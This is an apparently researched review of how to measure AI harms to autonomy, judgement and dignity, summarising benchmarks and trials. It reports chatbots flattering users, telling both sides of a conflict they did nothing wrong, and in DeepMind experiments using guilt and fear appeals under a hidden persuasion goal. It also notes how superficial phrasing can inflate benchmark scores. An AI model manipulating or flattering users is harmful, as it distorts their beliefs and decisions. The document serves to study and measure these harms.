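Developers need to measure loss of autonomy before they release a model, when they don't yet have a million conversations to study. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no human users. It defines agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment, and it tests models for six behaviours that the team expects to support agency. A language model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the team kept 500 varied ones for each behaviour. The scores in the table are averages across 25 models available in 2025.

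| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | Asking for it | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, above money | Helping on the user's terms | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false claim in it | Pointing out the error | 40% |
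| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Helping the user work it out | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the risks | 33% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, scores each reply by starting at 10 and deducting points for faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result but doesn't want it explained directly. A reply that asked guiding questions and suggested an experiment lost no points. A reply that simply explained the answer lost 7 points for giving the solution, 5 for requiring no thought, 4 for asking no questions and 2 for not helping the student learn further. The deductions totaled 18, so it received the minimum score of 0.

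The results vary too much for an overall score to be informative. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but came last among developers on avoiding value manipulation, with 25%. xAI's Grok models did well when supporting the user meant following instructions, but badly when it meant pushing back. They scored 18% on deferring important decisions, compared with 60% for Anthropic's. Newer models weren't always better. Three Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored 12–24%.

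A high score shows that a model gives the kind of answer the designers consider supportive, but not that anyone keeps more control of their life as a result. A student who wants to learn may be grateful for guiding questions, while one with a deadline may paste the same message into another chatbot. Someone who has thought for months about leaving a job and wants a blunt opinion may feel patronised if a model refuses to give one.

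The six behaviours also rest on different ideas of autonomy. A model earns points for accepting a user's strange values in one test and for declining a user's explicit request in another. People also disagree about such cases. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, the average agreement between one rater and the rest was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the judge model's scores and the average human score was higher, at 0.58.

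Developers could also raise their scores through superficial changes. In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues noticed that their automated grader sometimes gave different judgements on two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A user who follows the advice either way gains little from the extra words. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating their benchmark as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise, and suggest randomised trials to find out how the behaviours affect people. The benchmark is more useful for spotting changes that developers may not have intended, such as the drop between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.

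### Persuasion and manipulation

Experiments with human participants can show whether an AI system changes what people think or do. To measure loss of autonomy, they must also distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, because a person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument is still using their own judgement.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts and reasons that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this view, manipulation is wrong as a process even when it fails. It can also cause a second harm if it leads the person to a belief or action that is bad for them.

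The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two groups then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive the other. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

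On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed opinions more than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign a petition. The version told to manipulate used a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but it was not significantly more effective.

Results on the other subjects were more mixed. On investments, both versions beat the cards at reversing people's views and at getting them to stake their bonus, but the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held. On supplements, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than either alternative, while the version told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore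 can't assume that a manipulation result from one subject in one country holds elsewhere.

Studies of political persuasion also suggest that manipulation isn't the main source of AI's influence. Akbulut and colleagues cite large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies affected persuasion more than personalisation or the model's size did. They also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in the United States, Canada and Poland, where AI persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence. If so, a model can be very persuasive and still leave people's ability to reason intact. Counting every changed vote as an autonomy harm would be a mistake, though a company that can change millions of votes has considerable power even if it uses only good arguments.

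The DeepMind experiments don't fully separate manipulation from rational persuasion. The model concealed its goal in both conditions, so by the team's own definition even the less manipulative version wasn't using purely rational persuasion. Researchers could add a group that talks to a model that announces which side it is arguing for. They could also ask participants for their opinions again after revealing the hidden goal, which would come close to Christman's test for authentic desires. A participant who had been convinced by evidence would have some reason to keep the new opinion, while one who had responded to guilt might drop it.

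Ethics also limits these experiments. Researchers can't try to persuade people to give up their savings, so they use small bonuses and short conversations. The results show that influence is possible, but they are weak evidence of how a chatbot's mortgage advice would affect someone who trusts it after a year of daily use.

### Following users over time

Dependence takes time to develop, so some researchers follow the same people for weeks. One of the first large trials was a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). It compared a text chatbot with a neutral voice version and a more engaging one. It also compared personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), participants filled in existing questionnaires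 on loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

People who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, socialise less and report more dependence, although these effects were small. Researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) adds that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so changes over the month could reflect trends in the whole population.

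Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, dealt with part of this problem by controlling how warm the chatbot was. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to make five versions, from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

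The trial used a distinction from addiction research between *liking* something and *wanting* it. At first, people found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with warmer chatbots. Most of this increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also felt less understood over time. A month with a warm chatbot brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one.

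The researchers measured behavior as well as self-reports. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more distress about separation. Some were probably just being polite, but people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as others were after a single conversation.

Questionnaires cover feelings that behaviour doesn't reveal. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) adapts one newer scale for Spanish speakers. The scale separates instrumental dependence, such as relying on a model to make decisions, from relational dependence, such as preferring its company. Other questionnaires draw on the work of the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who regard autonomy as a basic need alongside competence and close relationships.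 These measure how far people feel that they act by choice and how far they feel pressured.

These questionnaires can miss adaptive preferences, because someone who happily does whatever a chatbot suggests may report no pressure. People also judge themselves more kindly than they judge others. Junior software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) recognised dependence on AI in other people but consistently denied it in themselves. Usage data won't correct this bias, because heavy use can look like success. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that robots that anticipate what people want and save them effort can erode autonomy while raising scores for engagement and efficiency.

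Some tasks measure reliance without asking people about it. In a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). They then had to suggest new uses for a household object while an AI offered ideas, some of them impossible. Anyone who accepts an impossible idea has relied on the AI too much. Nobody can verify advice on whether to forgive a sister or move in with a partner, but *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) argues that research on reliance needs to extend to such subjective questions.

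### Influenced compared with what?

Measures of lost autonomy also depend on the choice of baseline. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies. The difference is 16 percentage points, and part of the control group's 59.5% may reflect how readily people say yes to such a question.

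Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependence forming. That figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it doesn't measure the effect of warmth. Compared with cold chatbots, warm ones produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or roughly 4 percentage points. Warm chatbots that discussed emotional subjects produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with cold ones that discussed politics.

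Comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one shows the effect of warmth, and comparing a chatbot with one-sided cards shows what conversation adds to biased reading. Neither comparison shows how people would have chosen without any influence, and it is doubtful that anyone ever chooses that way, since people already take advice from parents, friends, advertisers and search engines. In a hypothetical example, 40% of unhappy employees resign after talking to a chatbot, 30% after reading a leaflet and 50% after talking to a friend. The chatbot raises resignations by 10 percentage points compared with the leaflet and lowers them by 10 compared with the friend, but neither figure shows which employees made the decision for their own reasons.

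A chatbot that suggests other options may increase the autonomy of someone whose partner controls every decision, even if that person then relies on it heavily. A trial's average effect would combine the results for such people with those for people who had managed well on their own. A better trial would include several comparison groups, such as people with a human adviser and people with no adviser, and report separately on those who started with little support.

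People without previous exposure are also becoming harder to find. In the year before the British four-week trial began, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A trial that gives everyone a new chatbot can measure only how much that chatbot adds to the influence of the AI they already use.

### When people endorse their dependence

Suppose a woman with a poor memory asks a chatbot every morning what to do and in what order. She becomes anxious when the service is down and would score high on any dependence scale. She also says she has never had so much control over her life. Counting her as harmed would override her own judgement in order to protect her autonomy, but taking every such statement at face value would also count as unharmed those people who are content only because they have stopped wanting what they cannot have.

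Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a harm in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They ask instead whether it leads to one of the three distortions. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) offers a more practical test for each decision that involves a person's values: whether the user freely asked for or endorsed the guidance, whether the user's own goals shaped it, and whether the user evaluated it before acting. The woman could pass all three parts if she chose the goals for her day and sometimes changed the plan.

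The first condition rules out very little, because users in the Claude study nearly always asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. The third is more demanding, because a transcript can show that someone answered "perfect" and sent a message unchanged, but not whether they thought about it for an hour first.

Comparing liking with wanting can reveal some unwelcome dependence, because a person who wants a chatbot more while enjoying it less may have a habit they don't endorse. But liking and wanting rose together in 45.2% of participants in the British trial. The measure can't distinguish those who had presumably found something valuable from those who may have been content while losing autonomy, as philosophers worry.

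A stronger test would ask people whether they endorse the habit after a break from it. Researchers could pay a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month, show everyone a record of the decisions they had handed over, and then ask how much they want to delegate in future. If the woman with the poor memory went back to her morning plan after a month without it, her endorsement would carry more weight than a satisfaction score collected while she was using it. The test would also need a safe substitute for people who can't manage without help. It still wouldn't satisfy every philosopher, because Hill's deferential wife might spend a month away from her husband and return with the same preferences.

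## How can damage to knowledge and judgement be measured?

Epistemic harm can affect a person's beliefs and skills, the range of views in a society, or whose word people take seriously. Hallucination benchmarks and similar tests check whether a model's statements are true. False statements can cause all these harms, but true statements can mislead people too.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) demonstrated this with a guessing game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule from further examples supplied by a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot chose the examples, 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses rose by 5 points out of 100. When the examples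 came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points.

This can happen even to people who reason well. Suppose that 10 sequences fit the narrow guess and 100 fit the true rule, and that someone thinks the two are equally likely. The chatbot shows them 8-10-12, which they take to be a random example of the rule. That example is ten times as likely under the narrow guess (1 in 10) as under the true rule (1 in 100), so the odds in favour of the narrow guess become 10 to 1. A second example of the same kind makes them 100 to 1. But the chatbot picked both examples to match the guess, so they are no evidence for it. A random example of the true rule would have had a 90% chance of ruling the guess out.

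The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison with random examples was exploratory and more people dropped out of the random-example group than any other. In a planned comparison, examples chosen to confirm people's guesses led to fewer discoveries than examples chosen to contradict them (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect on confidence was much clearer. A fact-checker reading the conversations would have found little to correct, because the examples fit the rule.

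### Flattery and personal conflicts

Requests for personal advice often have no correct answer, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares replies from 11 models with replies from people. The benchmark records whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. On 3,027 requests for advice, 72% of the models' replies validated the user's feelings, compared with 22% of human replies.

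A model could score highly on this measure simply because it is kind. *FIGS* (2026), which describes a rival test, criticises ELEPHANT for counting warmth towards sycophancy. Deliberately cold replies written for that paper passed ELEPHANT, but most failed the rival test, which checks whether a reply gives an appropriate amount of validation. The human comparison is also disputed. In an exchange of letters in *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng pointed out that people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues agreed that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", since people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant.

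Another part of ELEPHANT avoids both problems. It takes 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and presents each one from both sides. Someone with consistent standards might side with either person, but wouldn't tell both that they had done nothing wrong. The models told both people this in 48% of cases. The result may still depend on how people access the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts the test to compare chat interfaces with the interfaces that programmers use.

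These scores describe what models write. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what flattery does to people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, those who got approval felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a conflict that Reddit users had judged to be their fault. Participants also trusted the approving replies more and rated them more highly, as users had at first with the flattering GPT-4o update.

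The imagined conflicts came with an outside judgement that the person was at fault, so by that standard it was a mistake for them to become more convinced they were right. In the real conflicts nobody had established who was right, and some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as mild approval. They measure the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving replies, which could come partly from disapproving replies making people more apologetic.

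*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. They also showed no difference in intellectual humility from the neutral group, though they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral chatbot did. Neither study directly repeats the earlier experiments, and two researchers, Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, worked on both projects, so an independent replication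 would still be valuable.

Warning people about a chatbot's flattery may not protect them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to the same sycophantic chatbot about a conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had no reliable effect on how right they felt or whether they planned to make amends. Researchers who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the warning worked.

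### Flattering advice compared with no advice

Few of these results show whether people would have judged better without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, giving money away and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their final choice.

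The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. On questions with a correct answer, the chat also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A chatbot instructed to flatter more brought people together less, but didn't leave them further apart than those who had no chat.

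This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful facts, and regular users had learned to discount its flattery. The result is good evidence that sycophancy in a transcript doesn't always lead to worse decisions. It is weaker evidence about quarrels with a partner, where a chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few independent facts to offer. Politics may also differ. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites work by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic conversations made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, however, that study found no effect from standard models, only from some that were instructed to flatter or disagree.

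### Following wrong answers

A person over-relies on AI when they follow it even though it is wrong. To measure this, researchers need questions with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. They also need to record how often people reject correct suggestions, because an intervention that reduces over-reliance can make people distrust everything the AI suggests.

Suppose people answer true-or-false questions with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and accept 90% of its correct suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones. They will get 80% of the questions right. Now suppose a warning cuts the acceptance rates to 60% and 40%. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong suggestions people accept, has fallen by a third, but they now get only 60% of the questions right.

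An experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), cited in Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), found that imperfect fact-checks from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In a study by Bo and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a sycophantic assistant made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

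### What people can do without the AI

Lost skill shows up only when people work unaided. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning. They compared these people's next three answers with those of people who had worked alone throughout.

In the first experiment, on fractions, former AI users solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. But the team had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with the assistant could pass that check without knowing any arithmetic. The AI group may therefore have kept more weak students. The team fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. AI users also skipped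 more problems in all three experiments, although the difference was not significant in the second.

People who had asked the AI for answers did worse than those who had asked for hints, but participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain this. The comparison group had also just practised on the same kind of problem, so the gap could reflect missed practice more than the loss of an existing skill. The tests came too soon to show whether the gap would last.

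The results of other randomised studies are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two of the studies in the table, by Shen and Tamkin and by Contractor and Reyes. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university-style test of the same question, in which some students on a mathematical proofs course got AI access earlier than others.

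| Study | Task | People | Later unaided performance, AI group against comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | 585 | 71% of problems solved, against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% of problems solved, against 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Learning a new programming library | 52 | Quiz score 17% lower |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Mathematical proofs | 152 | Exam score of 70.0, against 71.5 (not significant) |
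| Contractor and Reyes | Studying for a supervised test | 211 | Test score 0.27 standard deviations higher |

In the proofs course, earlier access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points, so a teacher who looked only at homework would have thought the AI was helping students learn. Contractor and Reyes found a real gain, enough to lift an average student above about 61% of the comparison group, and most of it remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain things. The effect seems to depend heavily on what the AI does for people. In a high-school mathematics trial described by Trattner, unrestricted AI harmed students' later performance without it, while a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the problem.

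*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the price of help in a logic game. People improved less when AI help was cheap than when they had none, but the evidence for this difference was weak. Studies over longer periods are more worrying but harder to interpret. In one that Trattner cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign clinics to use AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop.

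### Estimating the net effect

A list of epistemic harms alone would be misleading, because AI also corrects mistakes and teaches people. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who had used AI for a work task did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better. People answered the questions right after the task, so the result doesn't show a lasting gain in skill.

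To compare benefits and harms, researchers need to measure both what people can do with the AI and what they can do later without it. Trattner proposes a trial for people who use AI to check claims. It would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

- an AI that gives its verdict first
- an AI that shows the evidence and asks for the person's own judgement before giving its verdict
- practice at checking claims without AI
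- an unrelated activity that takes the same time

After a delay, all participants would judge new claims without AI. The claims must be new because people might otherwise remember the AI's answers. Trattner calls the difference between two groups' results on this test the *epistemic transfer effect*. A separate measure compares performance with and without the AI at a given moment.

Suppose people who practised with the verdict-first AI later judge 66% of claims correctly on their own, compared with 72% for people who practised without AI and 62% for people who didn't practise. The result depends on the baseline, as it did for the student who relied on a chatbot to judge news stories. The AI group does 4 percentage points better than people who didn't practise, but 6 points worse than people who practised without AI.

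Now suppose that people from the AI group get 85% right whenever they have the AI. If they have it for a share *a* of the claims they meet, their overall accuracy is

85*a* + 66(1 − *a*)

This exceeds 72% when *a* is above about 0.32. So if they have the AI for more than about a third of claims, they will judge more claims correctly than people who practised alone and never use AI. The comparison would be less favourable if people who practised alone could also use the AI when needed. The comparison also treats all mistakes as equal. A person who is usually right with AI may still be worse off if the few claims they face alone include a scam or a medical emergency.

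Finding no significant difference on the delayed test would not be conclusive either, because a small trial can easily miss a real loss. Researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider negligible, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

### When everyone gets the same answer

Gains for individuals can harm society. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that generative AI made individual writers more creative but reduced the variety of their writing as a group. Similarly, a chatbot that draws people towards a sensible answer may make their opinions more alike.

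One way to measure variety is the exponential of *Shannon entropy*, which gives an effective number of views:

D = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of people who hold view *i*. If four views have 25% each, D is 4. If one view has 85% and the other three have 5% each, D is about 1.8. People still hold all four views, but the population is less varied than one split evenly between two views.

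Accuracy may be the same whether an AI system gives users a range of views or gives them all the same one. For example, there could be four reasonable explanations of why a war began, each consistent with the evidence. A benchmark that scores each answer separately would give all four full marks, so its average would be the same whether 100 users received a mixture of explanations or the same one 100 times. To detect the difference, a tester has to compare the answers with one another.

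Mistakes are also more dangerous when everyone makes the same ones. Suppose five doctors each have a 10% chance of misjudging a case. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is under 1%. If all five follow the same model, and it is wrong 10% of the time, that chance rises to 10%. Each doctor is still right 90% of the time, but a second opinion from one of the others would repeat the first doctor's mistake.

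The index depends on how the analyst defines a view, just as incident counts depend on categories. Merging two of the four equally common explanations into one lowers D from 4 to about 2.8, although nobody has changed their mind. Greater variety also isn't always better. If people in a town stop believing a false rumour about their water supply, D will fall even though they are better informed.

The best-known claim that AI makes ideas more alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. They collected open-ended questions from real users and examined how often a model repeats itself and how similar different models' responses are. In their main example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters.

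*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three central results from the original paper. When the researchers labelled what each metaphor compared time to, the metaphors did not form two clusters. The researchers also objected that the original paper compared the similarity of answers to the same question with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions. Any two answers about time will have more in common than one about time and one about cooking, even if people wrote both. Some unexplained similarity remained after the researchers allowed for this, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

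Similar wording also doesn't necessarily mean similar beliefs. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), by Wright and colleagues, therefore measures variety in the claims that models make about the world. It found that variety generally increased over time, and increased further when models could retrieve documents before answering. This is encouraging, but it describes only what models write. To find out whether people's own views are becoming more alike, researchers would have to survey users and comparable non-users over several years.

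### Whose word counts

Measures of accuracy, skill and variety don't show whether a system treats some people as less believable than others, which Fricker called testimonial injustice. One test is to keep a statement the same and change only who seems to be making it. Psychologists have long used a similar method on people. In 1960, Wallace Lambert and colleagues played recordings of bilingual speakers, each reading a passage in both English and French, to students in Montreal. The students thought they were hearing different people, so differences in how they rated the same speaker reflected their attitudes to the language.

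A tester could give a model the same complaint about damp in a flat, written once in standard English and once in a regional dialect, and ask how likely it is to be true. If the answers averaged 80% for the standard English version and 68% for the dialect version, the model would have rated the dialect speaker's complaint 12 percentage points less credible.

A test of whether a model unfairly discounts what someone says is harder to design than an accuracy benchmark. Some details about a speaker are good evidence, since a plumber's account of a leak may deserve more weight than a passer-by's, so the tester has to vary only details that have no bearing on the truth. A model's output also seldom shows how much weight it gave to someone's account. A model that summarises complaints for a landlord may leave one out, and the tenant may never see the summary. Neither Weidinger and colleagues' six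 areas nor Shelby and colleagues' five themes has a main heading for this harm, so an audit that reports by heading would not show that tests for it were missing.

Wright and colleagues found that what models have learned about particular countries reflects English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language. This shows whose knowledge reaches users, as the Turkish and Kurmanji death tolls do, but it doesn't show whether a model would believe a local speaker less than an English speaker who offered the same evidence.

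The research on sycophancy suggests that chatbots may also give less weight to the word of someone who isn't in the conversation. In the experiments on personal conflicts, approving replies were less likely to mention or consider the other person's point of view. The chatbot may favour whoever is typing, which need not involve prejudice. Researchers could test for prejudice by reusing ELEPHANT's paired conflicts and changing only the absent person's accent, age or ethnicity. If the model sided with the user more often against some groups than others, flattery alone would not explain the difference.

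## How can harm to dignity be measured?

Developers usually look for dignity harms by searching a model's output for offensive words or by checking whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. Both methods are easy to run and catch real problems. But word searches miss demeaning sentences that contain no offensive words, and comparing error rates between groups misses a system that demeans everyone at the same rate.

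In one polite example from FairPrism, a 2023 dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses, the speaker compares women to Ferraris, which are nice to admire but impossible to get. FairPrism does not class the sentence as stereotyping or demeaning. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is both, because it presents all women as unattainable objects. Similarly, someone who praises disabled people for being brave may mean it kindly but still reduce them to a single trait.

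A different weakness of comparing groups is that it can miss harm the groups share. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot treats 10% of claimants from one ethnic group and 30% from another as if they were trying to cheat. An auditor would report a gap of 20 percentage points. If the developer changed the model so that it treated 30% of both groups this way, the gap would disappear, although the chatbot would demean more people. On Hellman's account, the office may also be demeaning claimants as a group, because it has power over them and treats them as less worthy of trust. Comparing ethnic groups can't reveal this, since everyone in the data is a claimant.

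### Classifying what a sentence does

Corvi and colleagues start from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to explain how people do things by speaking. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about someone's ability, but its purpose is to request the salt. Its effects depend on the hearer, who might pass the salt or refuse. A language model has no intentions, so the purpose of its output is whatever a human reader would normally take it to be.

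The paper uses this distinction to separate what a system does from the harm that follows. It defines three kinds of act:

- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as alike and different from others, and treats some trait as a sign of really belonging to the group. An example is the claim that gay men are not very masculine.
- **Demeaning** lowers a group by marking it as different, without making the trait a test of membership. An example is the claim that bisexual people are "messed up".
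- **Erasing** ignores differences that matter to people, or denies that a group exists. An example is the claim that bisexuality isn't real.

The team divides these into 36 more specific patterns, such as comparing people to animals or threatening to exclude them. A coder could take the Ferrari sentence through the scheme as follows:

1. The sentence contains no slur or insult, so its wording alone settles nothing.
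2. It describes how the speaker sees women. It is not a command, a threat or a promise.
3. The target is women in general, so the relevant social hierarchy is gender.
4. It reduces women to things that someone might admire or obtain. This matches the "objectifies" pattern, which counts as demeaning.
5. It also implies that women are all unobtainable and that this is what real women are like, which counts as stereotyping.
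6. By definition, an act of either kind helps to entrench a harmful hierarchy, so the coder records a representational harm.

The scheme also distinguishes groups from individuals. "Women are terrible at math" is a stereotype, but "Sally is terrible at math" may just describe Sally's test results. Corvi and colleagues put insults to individuals in a separate category, so an evaluator who counted only harms to social groups would not record a chatbot's insult that a user is stupid and worthless, even though the insult denies the user's standing as an equal.

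This approach is better than a word list at finding polite insults, and it gives coders smaller questions to answer. According to the paper, coders should agree more often as a result, but it reports no experiment to test this. The approach also covers only text, one utterance at a time, so it would miss harms that appear only when someone compares answers.

Step 6 is more debatable. The paper treats entrenchment as happening when a system produces the output, so a coder doesn't have to find anyone whose beliefs or treatment changed. This makes counting practical, but it assumes an effect that others might want to test. Some of the patterns are also politically contested. The paper counts arguing that a group shouldn't get special treatment as a form of erasing, but many people think applying the same rules to everyone is respectful. Evaluators can leave out patterns they don't accept, but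 readers need to know which ones they used.

### Measuring effects on people

Chien and Danks object to measuring only a system's output and propose including changes in what people think and feel. Nearly all the definitions of representational harm they reviewed pointed to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. But a bank's software might, for example, label someone a credit risk and still approve the loan. The applicant has lost no money or opportunity, but may come to think less of themselves.

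They also point out that an unflattering association isn't always wrong. A model that links low education with poor credit may be describing the economy accurately, and the information could help a government decide who needs support. This is another reason they want evidence of how an output affects people.

In their measurement plan, psychologists, social scientists and members of the affected communities first decide which harms are most likely in a particular use of an AI system. The team then decides whether to look for effects on individuals or on whole groups, chooses existing psychological scales, and adjusts them for the culture and period. Ideally, people answer the questions before and after using the system. Where this is impractical, researchers use changes in behaviour as indirect evidence of changes in thinking.

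For the conversation about soccer described earlier, the team could use a four-question scale of perceived competence or a 23-question scale of feelings of inadequacy. But it is hard to choose the right questions before a conversation begins, because nobody knows yet that soccer will come up. Some effects might also take years to appear, and would then be difficult to trace to one conversation. Chien and Danks suggest learning from research on films and online courses, which has faced similar problems.

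None of these scales measures dignity itself. A girl's confidence might fall because a chatbot treated women's soccer as unimportant, or because a coach gave her honest and respectful criticism. The scale would give the same result in both cases. Researchers could isolate the effect of demeaning language by randomly assigning people to read demeaning or respectful versions of the same answer and comparing their scores.

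An experiment from before the release of ChatGPT measured dignified treatment more directly. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) asked 478 North Americans to imagine being patients. Each person read two or three short scenarios from a set of 20, in which either a health professional or "an AI healthcare app" used the same information to make a decision about the patient. In some scenarios, the patient was or wasn't diagnosed with an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others, the patient did or didn't get a kidney or a ventilator.

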